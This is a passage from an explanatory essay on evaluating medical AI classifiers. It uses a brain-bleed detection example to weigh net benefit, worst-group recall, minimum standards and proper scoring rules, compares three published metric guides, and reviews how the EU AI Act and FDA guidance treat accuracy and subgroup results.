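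The same data show that a useful model's advantage can be modest. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX caught 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and raised 164 false alarms, for a net benefit of 0.443. Advanced surgery for everyone would have scored 0.428. The difference is equivalent to finding about 1.4 more cancers per 100 women with no additional unnecessary surgery. ADNEX's recall of 95% makes its advantage look larger than it is, because advanced surgery for everyone has a recall of 100%.

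When the plausible range of k includes the break-even point, the disagreement does matter. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) mentions prostate cancer, where a miss may lead to death and a false alarm to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Patients weigh those outcomes differently, so no single k is right for all of them. A model that reports a risk instead of only a yes or no lets each patient choose a threshold. An institution that has to make one decision for everyone, such as how to route brain scans, should at least publish the k it used and the k at which its choice would change.

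### Should the worst-off group decide?

Choosing A for its worst-group recall means that five more children and 95 fewer adults have their bleeds flagged each year. It also avoids 2,970 false alarms, but worst-group recall doesn't count those. Choosing by worst-group recall alone would still favor A however many other people that harmed. The measure is also unaffected by better results in other groups, so a third model with 70% recall for everyone would tie with A, although it would miss 95 more adults than A.

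Someone who supports the rule can answer that averages have the opposite fault, since a group that makes up 5% of patients will nearly always lose to one that makes up 95%. Expected cost can take this into account if a miss in a child counts for more than a miss in an adult. Let m be that ratio. B then costs less than A as long as

95k − 5mk is greater than 2,970.

At k = 100, A is the better choice only if m is above 13. People who use the worst-group rule to choose A in effect assume that m is that high, without having to say so. Some people will think a factor of 13 is right for children, but they should have to defend it.

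The worst group is also often too small to give a reliable score. If each model is tested on separate cases, detecting a difference between 70% and 60% recall with 80% power takes about 350 bleeds per model. These hospitals see 50 bleeds a year in children, so they would need several years of scans to be confident that A is better for children.

The hospitals in this example don't have to choose between A and B, because they know every patient's age before the software runs. If they used A for children and B for adults, they would catch 890 bleeds with about 4,800 false alarms, better than B alone on both counts. Splitting cases works whenever staff or software can recognise the slice in advance and the hospital can afford to run both models. It doesn't work for slices that only become apparent later, such as unusual bleeds that look like healthy tissue.

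### Can developers game a minimum standard?

A minimum standard is a compromise between judging by the average and judging by the worst group. A model must reach a set score on each group the standard covers, and the average decides among the models that do. The weakness is that developers know which groups are covered. The maker of B could lower the threshold for children until the model catches exactly 33 bleeds in the test and do nothing for patients with earlier brain surgery, whom the standard doesn't cover.

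Some of this tuning is welcome, since catching three more children's bleeds is what the standard was for. It becomes a problem when the model improves on the test cases but not on new ones. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) asks companies to set their success criteria before a study begins and to explain how they keep the test data from the model's developers, to prevent "opportunistic tweaking". Buyers can go further by testing on new cases, keeping a few slices secret, and adding a slice whenever an accident reveals one.

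Van Calster and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a rule such as "find at least 90% of cancers" has no basis in decision theory. Meeting it may require very different thresholds depending on how common the cancer is and how well the model separates it from harmless cases. Suppose B needed 600 extra false alarms to catch the three extra children, or 200 per child. A hospital that considers a miss as bad as 100 false alarms would contradict itself by accepting that.

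This is a good argument against choosing a minimum recall by instinct, but it is weaker against a minimum based on the care patients already receive. If doctors working without software promptly notice 65% of bleeds in children, a hospital has good reason to reject a model that would lower that figure, even if the average improves. Koopman and Widen made a similar argument about road users. The standard also needs a limit on false alarms, because a model that flags every child's scan will meet any minimum recall.

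### When only one number will do

A developer who has to choose automatically among thousands of versions of a model can't study a decision curve for each. Competitions also need a single score to name a winner. Flores and colleagues propose averaging the expected cost over the range of harms that experts consider plausible. They put the two harms on a scale where a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, so that c = 1/(1 + k). Between a lower limit c₁ and an upper limit c₂,

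average cost = 1/(c₂ − c₁) × ∫ [c × (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate + (1 − c) × prevalence × (1 − recall)] dc.

This is a restricted form of the Brier score, the proper score used for the weather ensembles. The ordinary Brier score averages over every c from 0 to 1, so half of its weight falls on values where a false alarm is worse than a miss. In the brain-scan example, less than 3% of the weight would fall on values of k above 33, where B is better than A. Restricting the range removes that problem.

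It still leaves choices to make. Suppose experts place k between 20 and 100, and the two brain-scan models keep their thresholds. The average weighted error per 100,000 scans is then nearly the same, at 256 for A and 254 for B. Flores and colleagues also offer a version based on log loss, another proper score, that gives more weight to values of k at which misses are much worse than false alarms. On that version, the average is 248 for A and 232 for B, so B is clearly better. The models also aren't interchangeable despite the near-tie, since B's weighted error is 27% lower than A's at k = 100 and 19% higher at k = 20. Anyone who publishes a single number like this should also publish the range of k behind it and the value at which the ranking changes.

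### What the published guides recommend

Research papers seldom use any of these rules. Flores and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability, with more than half of the relevant papers at both using it. At CHIL, a health conference, AUROC was the most common. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used log loss. The language model probably misread some papers, but the gaps are too large for this to matter much.

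Flores and colleagues suggest choosing a metric by asking whether each decision can be made separately or cases must compete for a fixed number of places, such as intensive care beds, and whether the threshold is already known. For separate decisions, they recommend net benefit if the threshold is known and a Brier score or log loss if it isn't. For a fixed number of places, they recommend precision or recall within that number if the number is known, and AUROC or AUPRC if it isn't. They think the most common situation is separate decisions with an uncertain threshold, which accuracy and AUROC both suit poorly.

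Van Calster and colleagues judged 32 measures for medical models by two criteria. The first is whether a measure is proper, meaning that no other predictions are expected to score better than the correct probabilities. The second is whether it measures only statistical performance or only the consequences of decisions, with explicit weights for each kind of error. Seventeen measures met both criteria, 14 met one, and only F1 met neither. They recommend always reporting AUROC, a plot that compares predicted with observed risks, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the disease. Vickers, a coauthor, helped develop decision curve analysis, but the reasons for recommending it do not depend on his involvement.

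The ovarian tumour data show why the first criterion matters. There were 23% more cancers than ADNEX predicted. When the researchers corrected this underestimate, all the strictly proper measures improved, but accuracy, F1 and MCC at the 10% threshold got markedly worse. Higher predicted risks lead surgeons to flag more women, so they miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms. Accuracy, F1 and MCC penalised this trade, even though it is a good one when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

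*Metrics reloaded* instead based its advice on a Delphi process, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions and revise a proposal until enough of them agree. Seventy-three experts took part in five workshops and nine surveys between 2020 and 2022. Each part of the final proposal needed more than 75% agreement, and no more than 7% disagreed with any part. The group acknowledges that there is no good way to measure whether one set of metrics is better than another, so it relied on consensus. Consensus shows that many specialists find the advice sensible, but it can also preserve their shared habits.

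Users of the guide describe their problem in a standard form, called a problem fingerprint, which includes how common each class is and whether some errors are worse than others. A flowchart then leads from their answers to several recommended metrics, always with results for individual classes added.

The three guides give conflicting advice about several popular measures.

| Measure | Van Calster and colleagues | *Metrics reloaded* | Flores and colleagues |
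|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Advise against it | Recommends its general form, F-beta, for single classes | Not in their scheme |
| AUPRC | Advise against it | An option when classes are very unequal in size | For a fixed number of places, if the number is uncertain |
| AUROC | Essential | The default across thresholds | Same as for AUPRC |
| Accuracy | Advise against it | An option when all errors are equally serious | Suitable only if both errors cost the same |
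| Net benefit or expected cost | Essential | Expected cost when some errors are worse | Net benefit if the threshold is known |

Part of the conflict over F1 arises because the two guides cover different tasks. *Metrics reloaded* also covers finding objects in an image, such as tumours in a scan. Nobody can count the true negatives there, because there is no limit to the number of places without a tumour, so a measure that ignores them, as F1 does, is appealing. Van Calster and colleagues exclude that task from their criticism. But *Metrics reloaded* also recommends F-beta for deciding whether a whole image shows a disease, where true negatives exist and usually matter. The two guides disagree on that point, although five people, including Van Calster, co-wrote both.

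*Metrics reloaded* allows AUPRC for unbalanced classes because precision reflects how common the disease is. Van Calster and colleagues reject it because how rare a case is does not indicate how harmful it is, and the filter for dangerous messages supports their view. They also reject the partial AUROC that Richardson and colleagues recommend, for a similar reason.

These conflicts matter more to a researcher developing a model than to someone deciding whether to use one. When errors differ in seriousness, all three guides recommend a measure that weights them accordingly, and none recommends choosing by F1 or AUPRC. A bigger gap is that all three cover the formula in much more detail than the choice of slices to apply it to. B has the higher net benefit at k = 100, but a hospital couldn't tell from that figure how B performs on the children.

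### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, which include many used in education, law enforcement and medicine, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, accuracy here means how well the system does its job in general, not the share of right answers. The provider, usually the system's developer, must write technical documentation that lists and justifies its metrics and gives the expected accuracy both overall and for relevant people or groups. The Act therefore requires some slice results but sets no threshold.

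The Act's requirement covers groups of people, which leaves out some slices that matter for safety. It includes children but not subtle bleeds or scans from an old machine. A provider might still have to examine those under the Act's separate duty to manage risks. In most cases providers may assess their own compliance, although some products need an outside body to do it. The fine for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million.

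These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that extended the deadlines came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. *Article 13* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses named in the Act, such as education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Software that reads brain scans would probably belong to the second group.

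European standards bodies are writing a technical standard on accuracy and robustness that will give companies a recognised way to show compliance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to explain how to choose, measure and document metrics but to leave acceptable error rates to providers. Leaving the rates to providers makes sense because no single error rate could suit both an exam-marking system and a melanoma detector. But a company could then follow the standard and still choose a k that most patients would reject.

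Scientific reporting standards don't set a minimum level of performance either. TRIPOD+AI, which Van Calster and colleagues recommend, is a checklist for papers on prediction models that includes reporting results in key subgroups. STARD-AI is the equivalent for studies of diagnostic tests. Both cover only how researchers describe a study. ISO/IEC TS 4213, an international specification, describes ways to measure how well classifiers perform but doesn't set an acceptable level.

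In the United States, the FDA draft has the most detailed advice on slices. It warns that if a company evaluates only the whole population, good results in some subgroups can mask worse ones in others. It calls for a plan to analyse results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, hospital and equipment, which would cover subtle bleeds and old scanners. For software that assists a doctor, it describes studies that compare doctors working with and without the device, because the model's score alone doesn't show how people will use it.

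The draft sets no threshold for any slice. Companies propose their own criteria for success and must justify them clinically. A subgroup needs enough patients for a statistically reliable result only if the company makes a claim about it. Otherwise, the FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers" of patients. A company could therefore report 60% recall in children based on ten bleeds, when the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 85%. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* lists AUROC, sensitivity, specificity and predictive values among the metrics the draft mentions. None of these weighs the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm.

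The January 2025 draft is not binding, and even the final version will contain only recommendations. The FDA made finishing it a second-tier priority for fiscal 2026, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that it had become a top priority for fiscal 2027.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them as "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. Comparing the new device with the older one could expose a masked reversal, but only if both have results on the same slice. If B were the new device and A the old one, B's overall recall would look like an improvement, and someone would need A's 70% recall in children to see that B's 60% was worse.
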